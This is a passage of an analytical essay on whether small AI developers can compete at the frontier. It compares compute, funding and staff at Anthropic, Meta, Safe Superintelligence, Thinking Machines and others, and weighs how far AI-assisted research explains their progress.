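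The gap in compute between OpenAI and Anthropic was never as wide as the gap in revenue, because investors paid for chips that Anthropic's revenue could not yet cover. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google had also invested. In October 2025 Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, more than a gigawatt of capacity. OpenAI reported that its capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI spent more on compute than Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic's spending has since grown faster.

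Anthropic copied its rival's biggest breakthrough, reasoning models, and chose its market well by concentrating on programming, where customers pay a lot for a better model and its own researchers could use the product. This could have set off a loop in which Claude helped to build Claude, but the dates don't fit such a loop being the main cause of Anthropic's rise. The ratio of its rival's revenue to its own had already fallen from 20 to 2.2 by the end of 2025. In February 2026 the median Anthropic researcher reported that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. Todd is sceptical of such surveys and cites Greenblatt's estimate that even Mythos Preview raised productivity only about 1.6-fold, enough to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.2. Only one of 18 Anthropic researchers surveyed that spring thought that Mythos could already replace an entry-level colleague.

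AI has probably contributed more to what has happened since. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace covers the year to October 2026, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 was 3 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's own index. But by then Anthropic was spending almost $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, so it had stopped being small before AI sped up its research much.

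### Meta

Meta's experience shows that resources alone do not keep a developer at the frontier. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. Meta was then about five months behind the trend of the best ECI scores. That December, DeepSeek released V3, a better model trained with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 but did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes this gap to design improvements that Llama lacked.

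Meta's next models did poorly. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta advertised a high place on a public leaderboard, but had earned it with a special version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked 32nd. Meta delayed the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, and reportedly discussed abandoning it. By February 2026 the company was more than 19 months behind the ECI trend.

Meta had plenty of chips and staff, so its methods and organisation are the most likely reasons it fell behind DeepSeek in reasoning models. Patel and colleagues credit DeepSeek's early lead to its being a fast, focused and well-funded start-up without a large company's bureaucracy. That is plausible, but they wrote it in a week when praise for DeepSeek was widespread, and Google, which is as large as Meta, had released a reasoning model first.

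Meta responded by buying expertise. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI work. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and others for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with some pay packages reportedly exceeding $100 million. In October it cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division.

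The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It scored within a few points of the leaders on Artificial Analysis's index, and Meta said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. A tenfold gain in a year is more than the sixfold gain leading developers typically achieve, as one would expect from a company adopting methods already known elsewhere. Meta kept the model closed, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written in a 2024 essay that open-source AI was the path forward.

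Meta's recovery with Muse Spark suggests that smaller developers can't rely on a large one staying behind after it stumbles. Meta could pay for a second attempt within a year, while a small company that fell 19 months behind would probably have run out of money. The strongest public models of late 2026 still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but scaling01 lists Meta among the companies working on models of around 10 trillion parameters.

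### Start-ups with famous founders

Some start-ups have tried to compete with very few people and a lot of capital. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two others in June 2024. Three months later, with about ten employees, it raised $1 billion. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion in all, and investors valued it at $32 billion. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that summer at a valuation of $12 billion.

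SSI said from the start that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, and it had released no model by the end of 2025. Thinking Machines launched its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. It lets customers fine-tune open-weight models that other companies have trained. As of December 2026, neither start-up has released a model that ranks among the leading public ones.

The cost of a large training run cannot be the whole explanation. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $140 million, so SSI's $3 billion would pay for about twenty. But final training runs use only a minority of research compute, even at followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's comparison of research spending.

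Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview that SSI is less outmatched than it appears. He said large developers use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, so the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in budgets. That may have been fair in 2025, but it is harder to defend when Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter is three times everything SSI had raised by then.

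Larger developers can also easily hire people away from small teams. Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders, left for Meta in the summer of 2025. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, joined Meta that October, and two more of its founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026. Larger companies lose people too, but the three founders who left Thinking Machines were a large part of what its investors had paid for.

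These start-ups would be the best place to see whether AI can replace a large staff. If twenty people with AI could do the work of a thousand, SSI should be one of the first companies to show it. But SSI is secretive and plans to release nothing until it succeeds, so outsiders can't tell whether it is close to a breakthrough or has little to show.

### What five cases can show

Any list of notable small developers leaves out most of those that failed. Inflection AI raised about $1.5 billion and announced in March 2024 that its latest model came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Google and Amazon made similar deals that year with Character.AI and Adept, two more start-ups with well-known founders. The French developer Mistral went from under five months behind the ECI trend in July 2024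 to almost 18 months behind in February 2026. Someone choosing five promising small developers in 2023 might easily have picked these four and Anthropic, and would now have a much lower opinion of how well small developers do.

The survivors also had more resources than their reputations suggest. DeepSeek had few employees and a cheap training run, but it had tens of thousands of chips and a hedge fund behind it. Anthropic had the backing of two of the world's largest cloud companies within three years of its founding. Both cases are some evidence that a few hundred people can reach the frontier when someone else pays for the compute, but not that a team with a good idea and a modest budget can.

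Only Anthropic caught up with its larger rival and stayed level. It had less compute than OpenAI, but the gap was much smaller than tenfold by the time it caught up. DeepSeek and Moonshot had larger compute disadvantages and came within months of the leaders without passing them. This fits the view that good methods can make up for a moderate shortage of compute but not a severe one, though three companies are far too few to establish where the limit lies. The companies also differed in their exposure to export controls, the quality of their founders and their luck.

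These cases provide the least evidence about AI-assisted research, because most of this history predates it. DeepSeek matched o1 in January 2025, and in a trial METR ran over the following months, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. Moonshot's rise and Anthropic's growth up to the end of 2025 also came mostly from people, chips and borrowed methods. In 2026, Anthropic became the first company with good outside evidence that AI had sped up its research, but by then it was already one of the world's largest developers.
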